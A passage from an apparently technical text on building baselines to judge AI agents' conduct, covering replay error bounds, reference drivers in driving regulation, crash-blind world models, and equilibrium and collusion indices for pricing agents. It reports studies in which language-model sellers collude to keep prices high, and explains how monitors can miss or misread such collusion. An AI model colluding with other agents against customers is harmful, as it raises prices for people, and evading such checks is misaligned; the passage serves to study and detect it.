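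This is a worst-case bound, and for some models it is useless. If the true growth factor is exactly 1.5 and the model's is exactly 1.6, the model always predicts the wrong stock after a harvest that leaves the lake below capacity. The total variation is then 1, and the lemma allows almost any error. The actual error still compounds, but gradually. If five agents each take a tenth of the stock every month, the real stock shrinks to 75 tons after one month and 17.8 after six. The model predicts 80 and 26.2, so its error grows from 7 percent to 47 percent. Restarting the model each month from the real stock would stop the error from building up, but would also treat any earlier overfishing as part of the conditions.

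Meng and colleagues use the same side-by-side argument to bound the error in their replays. One source of error is the policy that finishes the runs, which may differ from the one of interest, for example because the language model has had more training since. Let ε be the largest difference between the two policies in any situation, in total variation, and let L be the number of decisions left. The other source is imperfect replay, which changes the probabilities of whole sequences of events by up to δ. The estimated difference between two actions is then wrong by at most

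2δ + 2 × min(1, Lε)

The factor of 2 appears because the error can raise one action's score while lowering the other's. The bound grows in proportion to L, not L², because the agent receives a single score at the end.

With ten decisions left, a policy difference of 0.02 and a replay error of 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. (Replacing Lε with the tighter 1 − (1 − ε)^L gives 0.47.) Suppose an observer estimates that an agent's action lowered the group's score by 0.3 compared with the reference. The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.2. The observer therefore can't use this bound to establish a defection when the estimated loss is less than 0.5. To establish a loss of 0.1 over ten decisions, the policy difference would have to be below 0.005 even if the replay were perfect.

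Actual errors can be much smaller than this. Meng and colleagues measured how far their estimates moved when the policy changed. The average change was 0.0099 after one training update. After eight updates of double the usual size, the average was 0.071, but one estimate in twenty moved by more than 0.23. An observer who wants to act on a small difference needs measurements like these for the system they are observing.

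### Reference drivers in automated driving

This method is most developed in automated driving. When another car suddenly pulls in ahead, conditions change within a second. If a crash follows, evaluators ask whether a careful human driver would have avoided it. Such conflicts last only a few seconds, so the model's errors have less time to build up than they would in a simulation of a fishery or a market.

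Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation separates preventable collisions from unpreventable ones by simulating a human driver in the same situation. The 2021 version called this driver "skilled and attentive", as de Gelder and Op den Camp note in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), and a 2023 version calls the driver "competent and careful".

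The 2023 version offers two such drivers as guidance, and both can only brake. The first has fixed delays. It detects a car moving in from the next lane once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g after a further 0.6 seconds. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds. The second projects the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger.

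These parameters determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose an automated car is closing on a slower one at 10 metres per second when the slower car starts to pull in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the fixed-delay driver's 1.15 seconds of reaction time, and by about 9.5 more during braking, so that driver avoids a crash if the gap is at least 21 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds one metre. A reference driver half a second slower would need 26 metres, and a crash that began with a 23-metre gap would then count as unpreventable instead of preventable.

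Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both simulated drivers against 38 near-crashes recorded in American traffic. In each, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. They removed the human's braking, kept the car at a constant speed until the simulated driver reacted, and let the other car follow its recorded path.

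The fixed-delay driver usually braked later than the human, by a median of half a second, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. In those three events, the other cars moved sideways quickly, but the driver's delay stayed the same. The anticipating driver never crashed and braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

None of the human drivers crashed, partly because Olleja and colleagues chose near-crashes, which by definition are events where the driver avoided a crash. But only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes, so leaving those out made little difference. The 24 events that would have ended in a crash if nobody had reacted are a better test of a reference driver's braking. The fixed-delay driver crashed in an eighth of them.

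If the reference driver reacts too slowly, the automated car will be excused for crashes that ordinary people avoid. If the reference driver is too cautious, the car may be blamed for crashes that no careful person could prevent. For example, a reference driver that brakes at another car's first small drift may already have slowed down when that car suddenly pulls in a few seconds later.

De Gelder and Op den Camp compared four reference drivers in situations from German motorways. They made the situations dangerous by shortening the starting gaps to as little as 0.2 seconds. Two of the reference drivers were versions of the drivers above. The third followed a rule from the regulation's main text, based on the time left before a collision. The fourth followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that brakes as soon as the car breaches a safe distance.

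| Reference driver | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Collisions in 4,820 cases of braking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 349 | 2,202 |
| Fixed-delay driver | 538 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 6 |
| Anticipating driver | 387 | 15 |

All four reference policies aim to represent a skilled and attentive driver, but when the car ahead brakes, one crashes in nearly half the cases and another in about one in 800. The time-to-collision rule and the fixed-delay driver do badly because they don't account for the car ahead slowing down, so they start braking too late.

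How the situation is described also affects the result. De Gelder and Op den Camp reran the recordings in simplified form, as the regulation does. When they described the braking of the car ahead only by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration, many of the failures disappeared. Treating a lane change as instantaneous gave the reference driver less time to react and produced failures that did not occur with the full recordings.

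Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its software with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo bases NIEON's response time and evasive manoeuvres on data from human drivers, then puts NIEON in the same conflict as the software. Another road user always starts the conflict, for example by running a red light. This standard is higher than ordinary driving because every real driver sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's surprising move.

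A longer response time would make NIEON easier to beat, as it would the regulation's fixed-delay driver. Waymo makes NIEON harder to beat by testing braking, swerving left and swerving right for it in each conflict and keeping the best result, whereas a human has to choose without knowing which will work. If only a swerve to the left would have avoided a collision, a Waymo car that braked and crashed does worse than NIEON, although it may have matched a reference driver that can only brake.

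Waymo groups conflicts by type and by the kind of road user involved, and requires its software's results to be comparable to NIEON's or better in each group. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the software to match NIEON in every conflict. The software can therefore pass despite crashing in some conflicts where NIEON avoids a crash, and the result depends partly on how Waymo draws the groups. Since Waymo also built the reference driver, an outside observer would want to check both the groups and the driver.

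### World models that leave out collisions

The regulation's simulations follow equations that people wrote. Developers increasingly use world models, which instead learn from recordings to predict what will happen next. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path for the car and generates video of the following seconds. It could in principle show what would have happened with a careful driver at the wheel.

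*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that two such models, Vista and GEM, usually fail to reproduce real collisions. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings that end in a collision and gave each model an image from shortly before impact, along with the path the car actually took. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. The paper attributes this to training on recordings of routine driving, which contain almost no crashes, so the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely.

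The collisions disappeared in several ways. Sometimes the other vehicle faded from view, changed course, or kept pace with the car so that the gap never closed. Most often, the simulated car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In those cases, the simulation no longer runs the policy the observer wants to test.

The researchers trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and real accident footage. It generated a collision in 86 percent of the same scenes, but also in 8 percent of 50 safe clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM. The older models' videos look realistic, so checking their visual quality would not reveal the problem.

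The direction of the error depends on what the observer compares. Suppose the judged car really crashes in 80 of 100 conflicts, a careful driver would crash in 40, and the rates above apply to all 100 conflicts. If the observer simulates both drivers in Vista, the judged car crashes about 8 times and the careful driver about 5, so the difference shrinks from 40 crashes to 3 and the judged car looks almost as safe as the careful driver. With the retrained model, the figures are about 70 and 39.

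If the observer simulates only the careful driver and compares it with the judged car's real record, the error is in the opposite direction. If the car crashed in 40 conflicts, as often as a careful driver would, but the simulated baseline is about 5 crashes, bad driving seems to have caused the other 35.

Survivorship bias can also affect models of other environments. A model trained only on lakes that stayed above the 5-ton collapse point has no examples of a collapse, so it may predict that the fish will return after an agent empties the lake. The agent would then appear to have caused the group only a few poor months.

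## Re-solving for equilibrium after the change

A simulation that lets the other agents respond needs a policy for each of them, and the observer rarely knows those policies. If the observer knows the agents' goals, it can derive the policies by solving for a Nash equilibrium under the new conditions.

Suppose two sellers offer similar products. Each sells 10 − 2p + r units per period, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and each unit costs c to make. A seller's profit is (p − c)(10 − 2p + r), which is highest when

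p = (10 + 2c + r)/4

With c = 1, the equilibrium price is 4, because each seller's best reply to a price of 4 is also 4. If the cost rises to 2.5 for both sellers, the best reply to a rival that still charges 4 is 4.75. But the rival will raise its price too, because its cost has also risen. The best reply to 4.75 is 4.94, the best reply to that is 4.98, and the prices approach 5, where neither seller gains by changing its price. An observer who assumed that the rival would stay at 4 would set the baseline at 4.75 and suspect a seller that charged 5.

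A seller's baseline can move even if its own costs do not. If only the first seller's cost rises to 2.5, the equilibrium prices are 4.8 and 4.2. The second seller charges more than before because it gains customers when its rival raises its price.

### From old prices to new ones

1. Estimate demand from prices and sales before the change.
2. Assume that the sellers were in equilibrium, and find the costs that would make their old prices best replies.
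3. Change the costs, demand, rules or number of sellers in the model to match the new conditions.
4. Solve for the new equilibrium.
5. Compare it with what the sellers did.

Peysakhovich and colleagues describe this as the usual way to predict the effect of new rules from a record of past actions. In the example, step 2 is easy because a seller that charges its best reply has a unit cost of p − q/2, where p is its price and q is the number of units it sells. A price of 4 and sales of 6 units imply a unit cost of 1. If a rise in the price of materials then adds 1.5, the unit cost becomes 2.5 and the equilibrium price becomes 5.

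More realistic demand functions often have no such formula, so researchers repeat the best-reply calculation on a computer. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied pairs of language models selling to customers whose sensitivity to price drifted over time. To find the equilibrium, Tian started from random prices and kept replacing each seller's price with its best reply until the prices stopped changing. The language models could not have done this because they did not know the demand function or each other's costs. This baseline therefore shows the prices that fully informed competitors would reach, which a compliant agent may not have been able to work out.

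Step 2 fails badly if the sellers were already colluding. Suppose they had agreed on a price of 5.5 when their cost was 1, and sold 4.5 units each. An observer who assumes they were competing infers a cost of 5.5 − 4.5/2 = 3.25. Adding 1.5 gives a new cost of 4.75 and a predicted competitive price of 6.5. The price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit at their true cost is only 6.25, so a perfect cartel would pass as competitive. An observer with access to the sellers' accounts could avoid this mistake by measuring costs directly.

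### The collusion index

To judge how serious a gap between the observed price and the baseline is, researchers compare it with the gap that full collusion would produce. In the example, the joint-profit price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, is (10 + c)/2. It rises from 5.5 to 6.25 when the cost rises. The collusion index is

(observed − equilibrium) / (joint profit − equilibrium)

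The collusion index is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the outcome that maximizes joint profit. Researchers calculate it from prices, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), or from profits, as Calvano and colleagues did for their Q-learning programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports both versions.

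Suppose both sellers charge 5.5 after the cost increase. Each then sells 4.5 units and earns 13.5.

| Measure | Benchmarks | Equilibrium | Joint profit | Observed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | New | 5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 0.40 |
| Profit per seller | New | 12.5 | 14.06 | 13.5 | 0.64 |
| Price | Old | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Profit per seller | Old | 18 | 20.25 | 13.5 | −2.0 |

An observer who doesn't update the benchmarks after the cost increase will conclude from prices that collusion is perfect, and from profits that they are far below the competitive level. Both errors arise because the cost increase itself raised prices and cut profits, independently of any collusion.

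Even with the right benchmarks, the price and profit indices differ. Combined profit changes little near its maximum, so the first part of a price increase brings most of the gain. In this example, a price index of x corresponds to a profit index of 1 − (1 − x)². The profit index falls once the price passes the joint-profit level, and it turns negative when x exceeds 2. At a price of 8, the price index is 2.4 and the profit index is −0.96. An observer who looked only at profits might conclude that the sellers were competing hard, even though customers were paying more than a cartel would charge.

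Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found this pattern in markets with four sellers, each run by a cheap language model. When all four used GPT-5 nano, the average price index over 20 runs was 1.78 and the average profit index was −0.15. The average price was 2.62, above the joint-profit price of 2.05. Lee therefore also sorted the runs into categories and labelled 14 of the 20 overpriced. The categories also help when an average is misleading. When all four sellers used a DeepSeek model, the average profit index was 0.24, but about half the runs ended near the competitive price and the rest well above it.

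Both benchmarks also depend on the number of sellers. In Lee's market, going from four sellers to two raises the equilibrium price from 1.33 to about 1.47 and lowers the joint-profit price from 2.05 to about 1.93. If two sellers left and the observer kept the old benchmarks, the remaining two would have a price index of about 0.19 when competing and 0.83 when colluding perfectly. The observer would wrongly suspect competing sellers of collusion and would underestimate collusion when it occurred.

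### Wrong costs and wrong demand

The accuracy of the new benchmarks depends on the estimates used to calculate them. In the two-seller example, each unit of error in the estimated cost moves the equilibrium price by two thirds of a unit. If the true cost were 3.25 instead of 2.5, the equilibrium price would be 5.5 and the sellers would be competing. The break-even error, the smallest that would reverse the verdict, is therefore 0.75.

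An unnoticed increase in demand could have the same effect. If each seller could now sell 11.5 − 2p + r units, the equilibrium price at a cost of 2.5 would again be 5.5. But each seller would sell 6 units instead of 4.5, so the mistake would be visible in the sales figures.

An error in the observer's estimate of customers' sensitivity to price is harder to notice. At a competitive equilibrium, a seller's margin equals its sales divided by the number of units it would lose by raising its price by 1. The observer believes that number is 2. If it is really 1.5, the competitive margin at sales of 4.5 is 4.5/1.5 = 3, which is the margin at a price of 5.5. A single observation of price and sales therefore fits both collusion with sensitive customers and competition with less sensitive ones. To tell them apart, the observer has to see how sales respond when prices change.

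### What small payoff errors guarantee

Researchers who estimate games from simulations have a general bound on the effect of such errors. If every estimated payoff is within e of the true one, for every agent and every combination of actions, then any equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2e-equilibrium of the true game. This means that no agent could gain more than 2e in the true game by changing only its own action.

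The proof takes one line. Let s be an equilibrium of the estimated game, and let s′ be the same set of actions except that one agent has changed its own. Write u for that agent's true payoff and û for the estimate. Then

u(s′) ≤ û(s′) + e ≤ û(s) + e ≤ u(s) + 2e

The first and last steps hold because every estimate is within e of the truth. The middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so switching to s′ cannot raise the agent's estimated payoff.

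*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives this result, and *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends it to approximate solutions. If the solver finds actions from which no agent can gain more than g by deviating in the estimated game, the bound becomes 2e + g. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, also prove the converse, that every true equilibrium is a 2e-equilibrium of the estimated game. A list of all the 2e-equilibria of the estimated game therefore includes every true equilibrium, though it may include others.

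Estimating every payoff to within a small margin of error e takes a lot of data. Two sellers with 21 possible prices each have 441 price combinations and 882 payoffs. If profits lie between 0 and 1, one of the methods Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use requires about 52,000 simulated periods per combination to bring all 882 estimates within 0.01 of their true values with 95 percent confidence. More simulation reduces only random noise, so it will not correct errors that arise because the simulator has the wrong demand function.

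The guarantee also covers payoffs, but the observer is judging actions. If an agent's profit hardly changes when it changes its price, a small error in estimated profit can produce a large error in the predicted price. When both sellers charge 5.5, either seller's best response is to cut its price to 5.125, which raises its profit from 13.5 to 13.78. Errors of 0.14 in estimated profits, or about 1 percent, can make 5.5 look like an exact equilibrium, although the true equilibrium is 5. In this example, profit errors of up to e can produce a price error of up to (4/3)√e, so the observer needs payoffs 100 times as accurate to make the price 10 times as accurate.

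When there are only a few possible actions, the error can be as large as the game allows. Suppose each seller can charge a high or a low price and earns the following profit:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 10 | 0 |
| Charge low | 10.02 | 5 |

Charging the low price is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge it. But if the observer overestimates the 10 by 0.01 and underestimates the 10.02 by 0.01, both charging the high price also becomes an equilibrium of the estimated game. The 2e result still holds, since neither seller could gain more than 0.02 by switching to the low price. Yet an observer who uses the high-price equilibrium as the baseline will not flag two colluding sellers. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, calls equilibria that exist only in the estimated game "spurious".

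### More than one equilibrium

A game can have several equilibria even when the observer knows every payoff. The two-seller example has two if sellers can charge only prices that end in .50. If the rival charges 4.5, a seller earns 11 at 4.5 and 10.5 at 5.5, so it also charges 4.5. If the rival charges 5.5, the seller earns 13.5 at 5.5 and 13 at 4.5, so it charges 5.5. Neither equilibrium depends on an agreement or a threat. The joint-profit price under this restriction is 6.5, so sellers charging 5.5 have a price index of 0.5 measured from the lower equilibrium and 0 measured from the higher one.

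Bichler and colleagues faced this problem because their simulated sellers chose from a list of prices. They set the zero of their index at the highest equilibrium, the choice most favourable to sellers. The prices were close together, so this choice made little difference.

Repeated games can have far more equilibria. Suppose the two sellers can charge any price and both charge 6.25, the price that maximizes their joint profit. Each threatens to charge 5 forever if the other undercuts it. Each earns 14.06 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 5.31 earns 15.82 once and 12.5 in every later period. Staying at 6.25 is more profitable as long as the seller values next period's profit at least 53 percent as much as this period's. Every price between 5 and 6.25 is then an equilibrium of the repeated game. This is an example of the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can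 sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium.

An observer who re-solved the repeated game could therefore justify almost any price the sellers chose. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* explains that researchers instead use the equilibrium of a single period as the competitive baseline. That choice is based on what the law requires of sellers. It would be the wrong baseline for the fishery, where agents who cared about only one month would empty the lake. The compliant outcome there is one of the cooperative equilibria, and the observer needs the agreement to identify it.

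In other settings, neither law nor agreement determines which equilibrium applies. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, tried more than 100 million parameter combinations in a model where two firms decide when to enter and leave a market. They usually found a single equilibrium. But when the market could not profitably support both firms, and firms discounted the future at ordinary rates and could reconsider reasonably often, up to 16 percent of combinations had several. These typically included two stable equilibria that were identical except that the firms' roles were swapped. A firm's baseline might therefore be to stay in the market under one equilibrium and to leave under the other.

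Past data may not show which equilibrium the firms will play after the change. Blevins and Jeong point out that this is unclear even if the firms played a single equilibrium before it. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, note that the set of equilibrium outcomes can jump when payoffs change slightly. An observer therefore can't assume that a small change in costs will leave the firms near their old equilibrium, and may have to report a range of outcomes that covers all the new equilibria.

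Some games have no equilibrium in which every agent makes a definite choice. In an example from Kline and Tamer, an odd number of firms stand in a circle, and each finds it profitable to enter a market exactly when the next firm stays out. With three firms, if the first enters, the second must stay out, so the third enters, and then the first should have stayed out. The equilibrium has to involve chance, so the baseline is a probability of entering. A single decision to enter or stay out is weak evidence of whether a firm followed that baseline.

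### Which equilibrium learning agents reach

Knowing how the agents learn can help an observer predict which equilibrium they will reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses agents that each form a belief about the others' policies and respond to it. From time to time, an agent checks its belief against what the others did and replaces it if it does not fit. It sometimes experiments with a new belief even if the old one fits, but does so less often when it is doing better. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement. If these experiments are rare enough, then over the long run the agents spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria where the worst-off agent does as well as possible.

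Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and monitor each other accurately enough, suitable learning settings guarantee that every firm earns more than in the competitive equilibrium. When the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the joint maximum.

Bichler and colleagues reached a very different result with simpler programs that choose prices according to how well each price has paid. They proved that one class of these programs, which rarely chooses a price whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's, ends up at or next to the one-period equilibrium in several standard markets. In their experiments with programs outside this class, most pairs in two-seller markets settled near the equilibrium, but two copies of a program called UCB-Tuned often kept prices high.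 Pairing UCB-Tuned with a different program brought prices down to the competitive level or slightly above it.

The contrast makes sense because the firms in Wang and Wu's model base their actions on recent periods, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating, while Bichler and colleagues' programs keep no record of past periods. Still, predicting that a program will collude does not make its collusion compliant. Information about learning helps the observer choose between acceptable equilibria, such as 4.5 and 5.5 in the example with limited prices.

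### When the agents have not reached equilibrium

Agents that are still learning may not be at any equilibrium. Suppose the two sellers have settled at a price of 5 with a cost of 2.5, and the cost falls back to 1, which lowers the equilibrium price to 4. If neither seller has reacted yet, the price index is 0.67 and the profit index is 0.89, close to perfect collusion. Slow reactions to a cost increase have the opposite effect. If the sellers are still charging 4 when the cost rises to 2.5, the price index is −0.8, which could hide an attempt to collude that is only beginning to raise prices.

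Waiting for prices to settle helps only if they settle. Lee counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most 5 of the last 50 periods. Markets without GPT-5 nano met this test in at least 14 of 20 runs, whatever the mix of other models. Markets where two or more of the four sellers were GPT-5 nano met it in at most 3 of 20 runs, and the market with one seller of each model met it in 5 of 20. In runs where prices kept changing, the index depends partly on when the observer measures it.

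Steady prices do not prove that the sellers have reached an equilibrium either. In 4 of the 20 markets where every seller used a Gemini model, prices stayed at 3.00, each seller's opening price. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By Lee's demand formula, each was earning about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit, and could have earned about 0.49 by cutting its price to 2 while the others stayed at 3. An observer who assumed these prices were an equilibrium and inferred costs from them, as in step 2, would greatly overestimate the sellers' costs.

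## Experiments in which the environment is changed on purpose

The Gemini sellers' mistake is visible only because Lee wrote the costs and the demand formula into the simulation, whereas an observer of a real market has to estimate both. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change the environment, calculate the correct baseline for the new conditions, and see which verdicts a different baseline would have produced.

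### Sellers that cut prices in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 theory explains why a cartel might charge less when demand is strong. For example, suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no production costs. Customers buy from whichever is cheaper, and total sales at price p are 6 − p in a slump and 10 − p in a boom. Booms and slumps are equally likely each period, and both sellers know which it is before they set prices. The most profitable joint price is 3 in a slump, which earns each seller 4.5, and 5 in a boom, which earns each 12.5.

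A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole market and doubles its profit for one period, after which the two compete and earn nothing. Undercutting gains 12.5 in a boom and 4.5 in a slump, but either way it costs the same future profit, an average of 8.5 per period. If sellers value each period's profit at 55 percent of the previous period's, that future profit is worth 8.5 × 0.55/0.45, or 10.4, which is too little to deter cheating in a boom. The cartel can prevent cheating by lowering its boom price to about 1.71, where the gain from cheating and the future profit lost are both 7.07. It can still charge 3 in slumps. If sellers are more patient and give the next period a weight of at least 0.595, the cartel can charge 3 in slumps and 5 in booms.

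*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* puts pairs of Q-learning programs in this market, with 1,000 pairs at each of 40 levels of patience. At a patience level of 0.76, 49 percent of the pairs learned to charge less in booms than in slumps, averaging 1.05 in booms and 2.11 in slumps. The theory also predicts lower prices in booms, but it predicts that sellers this patient could sustain prices of 3 in booms and 5 in slumps. At a patience level of 0.96, the most common outcome was a single price in all conditions, 2.66 on average.

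The competitive price in this market is 0 whatever the demand. Because the programs could charge only multiples of 0.5, it is also an equilibrium for both to charge 0.5. Neither baseline changes with demand, so competing sellers would have no reason to charge less in a boom. An observer who used the slump price as a fixed baseline would see the price halve in a boom and might conclude that the sellers had begun to compete. An observer who looked only at booms would often find both sellers charging exactly 0.5. Yet over booms and slumps together, these pairs earned 40 percent of the maximum joint profit.

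Whether they were colluding depends on the definition. Economists often reserve the word for high prices that sellers protect by punishing anyone who undercuts them. To test for this, the study forced one program to cut its price by 0.5 for one period and compared its profits with what it would have earned otherwise. Among pairs that charged a single price at a weight of 0.96, the cut was profitable in 17 percent of cases in slumps and 31 percent in booms, so punishment usually worked. Among pairs that charged less in booms, the cut was profitable about 55 percent of the time, so their high slump prices survived without an effective deterrent.

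The boom discounts also disappeared when only one program could see demand. Its rival could not tell that the low boom prices were an adaptation to demand, so it responded as if they were cheating. The resulting price wars left both programs charging low prices in every state.

### Changes in cost

Eschenbaum and colleagues matched frozen programs with unfamiliar rivals, and the programs stopped colluding even when nothing else in the market had changed. The researchers also matched programs with rivals whose costs, ranging from 1 to 1.7, differed from those in training. They gave sellers with higher costs better products, which kept the competitive margin at about 0.47 for every seller. A change in a rival's cost therefore didn't affect a program's own competitive price or the profits available from competing and from colluding.

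In the first 1,000 rounds against such a rival, the profit-based collusion index averaged 72 percent lower than in training. Profits were close to competitive levels when the sellers' costs differed only a little. When costs differed more, excess profit was higher, and the seller with the lower cost earned most of it.

The programs' policies had not changed, so an observer who compared their prices before and after would be wrong to conclude that they had given up a collusive policy. Someone who relied on their record in training would wrongly expect collusion to continue. Eschenbaum and colleagues explain the breakdown by showing that each program had learned responses suited to one particular partner. Two pairs could settle at the same high price but react differently to a price cut, so a program from one pair could not coordinate with a program from the other. When the researchers let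 programs remember only their own last price, the responses became simpler, and in some of the higher-cost markets these programs colluded with new partners as much as they had in training.

*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulates a market for access to AI models in which production costs fall after the sellers have started trading. In one treatment the paper highlights, the sellers passed only part of the saving on to customers, who were worse off than they would have been at the one-period equilibrium. The paper says this does not prove collusion.

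Incomplete pass-through is weak evidence of collusion because competing sellers also keep part of a saving. In the earlier two-seller example, competing sellers pass on two thirds of a fall in cost, and a perfect cartel passes on half. An observer who expected competing sellers to pass on the whole fall would accuse both of colluding.

General inflation requires another baseline. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) exposes learning sellers to inflation shocks. If inflation raises every cost and every customer's willingness to pay by 10 percent, competitive prices also rise by 10 percent, so a baseline fixed at the old price would make competitive sellers appear to be colluding.

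### Punishment or a return to habit

Researchers often treat a rival's response to a forced price cut as the best evidence of collusion, because the rival seems to be punishing the cut. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, repeated this test on pairs of trained Q-learning sellers and averaged the results over 80 simulations. When they forced one seller to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. But when they forced one seller to raise its price, the other still cut its price.

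A competing seller would not respond that way. In the two-seller example, when a rival changes its price by 1, a competing seller would change its own by 0.25 in the same direction. Punishment doesn't explain the response either, because a seller that raises its price has done nothing to be punished for. Grondin and colleagues suggest that the programs may simply have learned to return to a familiar price after any disturbance. The programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study also usually cut their prices after a rival's forced increase.

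Grondin and colleagues also held one seller's price permanently just above the competitive level. The other seller lowered its price too little and lost most of its customers. It was failing to adapt, but an observer who computed only a price index would read its high price as a sign of collusion. A more flexible program, which relied more on recent observations when its profits fell, cut its price immediately when its rival's price was temporarily held at the same level. This cut was an ordinary competitive response, since the program aimed to maximize its own profit, but it would have looked like retaliation.

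Measuring the profit from deviating avoids some of this ambiguity. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) trained sellers with a newer learning method that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. In 36 percent of simulations, a seller could not gain by deviating for one period, because the rival's response would cost it more than it gained. In the other simulations with high prices, the available gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

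Under a strict test, therefore, about a third of Frick's simulations would count as collusion by punishment. If the test ignored tiny gains from deviating, most of the rest would also count as having high prices close to an equilibrium. The sellers studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would fail even this looser test, because their gains from deviating were far larger.

### More sellers in the market

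Experiments with language models can check the baseline itself by giving the models no reason to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had copies of a DeepSeek model set prices in a simulated market where each unit costs 1 to make. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two sellers told to care only about the current period charged 1.472 on average, almost exactly the calculated equilibrium of 1.473. Two sellers told to value future profits charged 1.80.

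The same check failed with GPT-5 mini. In five runs, its short-sighted sellers charged 1.046, barely more than their cost. Its patient sellers charged 2.31, but only 1.044 when instructed to avoid collusion. The instructed sellers would make a poor reference policy, even though they are the same model and are trying to comply, because an observer using them would wrongly judge any seller charging the competitive price of 1.47 to be colluding.

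Keppo and colleagues then increased the number of DeepSeek sellers. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level with three, four and five sellers, but they measure all three figures from the equilibrium for two sellers. As in Lee's market, the correct baseline falls as sellers are added:

| Sellers | Average price | Above two-seller equilibrium | Equilibrium for this number | Above that equilibrium | Price index |
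|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

With three sellers, the average price equals the joint-profit price, so they did as well as a perfect cartel. Four and five sellers still collude less, as Keppo and colleagues concluded, but five no longer look almost competitive. The 15 percent figure is also a low estimate, because prices never settled in the five-seller runs and the researchers therefore recorded the lowest price in the final period.

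Their test for settled prices requires all sellers to stay within 5 percent of the lowest price for 100 periods in a row. Passing it shows that the prices are similar but not that they are high, and the short-sighted pairs passed it at the competitive price.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* did recalculate the baseline for a third seller. In its runs, two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers faced an entrant that drew its price at random from between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. The two-seller equilibrium of 1.47 ignores the customers the entrant attracts, so it is too high for this market. The three-seller equilibrium of 1.37 is too low because it assumes that the entrant also looks for its most profitable price. The study instead used 1.39, the price at which each of the two sellers is making its best reply to the other, averaged over the entrant's possible prices. With the entrant,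 the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint profit fell from 1.925 to 1.56.

Sellers whose instructions warned against undermining profitability charged 1.73 on average in seven runs without the entrant and 1.325 in seven runs with it. A lower competitive baseline accounts for 0.084 of the 0.405 drop. The rest reflects a change in the sellers' conduct, as they went from charging 0.257 above the baseline to 0.064 below it. If they had charged 1.43 with the entrant present, their prices would have seemed competitive against the old baseline, but the price index calculated from the new benchmarks would have been 0.24.

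The study also tested a penalty that reduced the sellers' profits when they charged more than 1.47. Since the penalty never applies at the competitive price, that price is still an equilibrium and the baseline does not change. The average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, entirely because the sellers' conduct changed.

### Sudden losses from a shared resource

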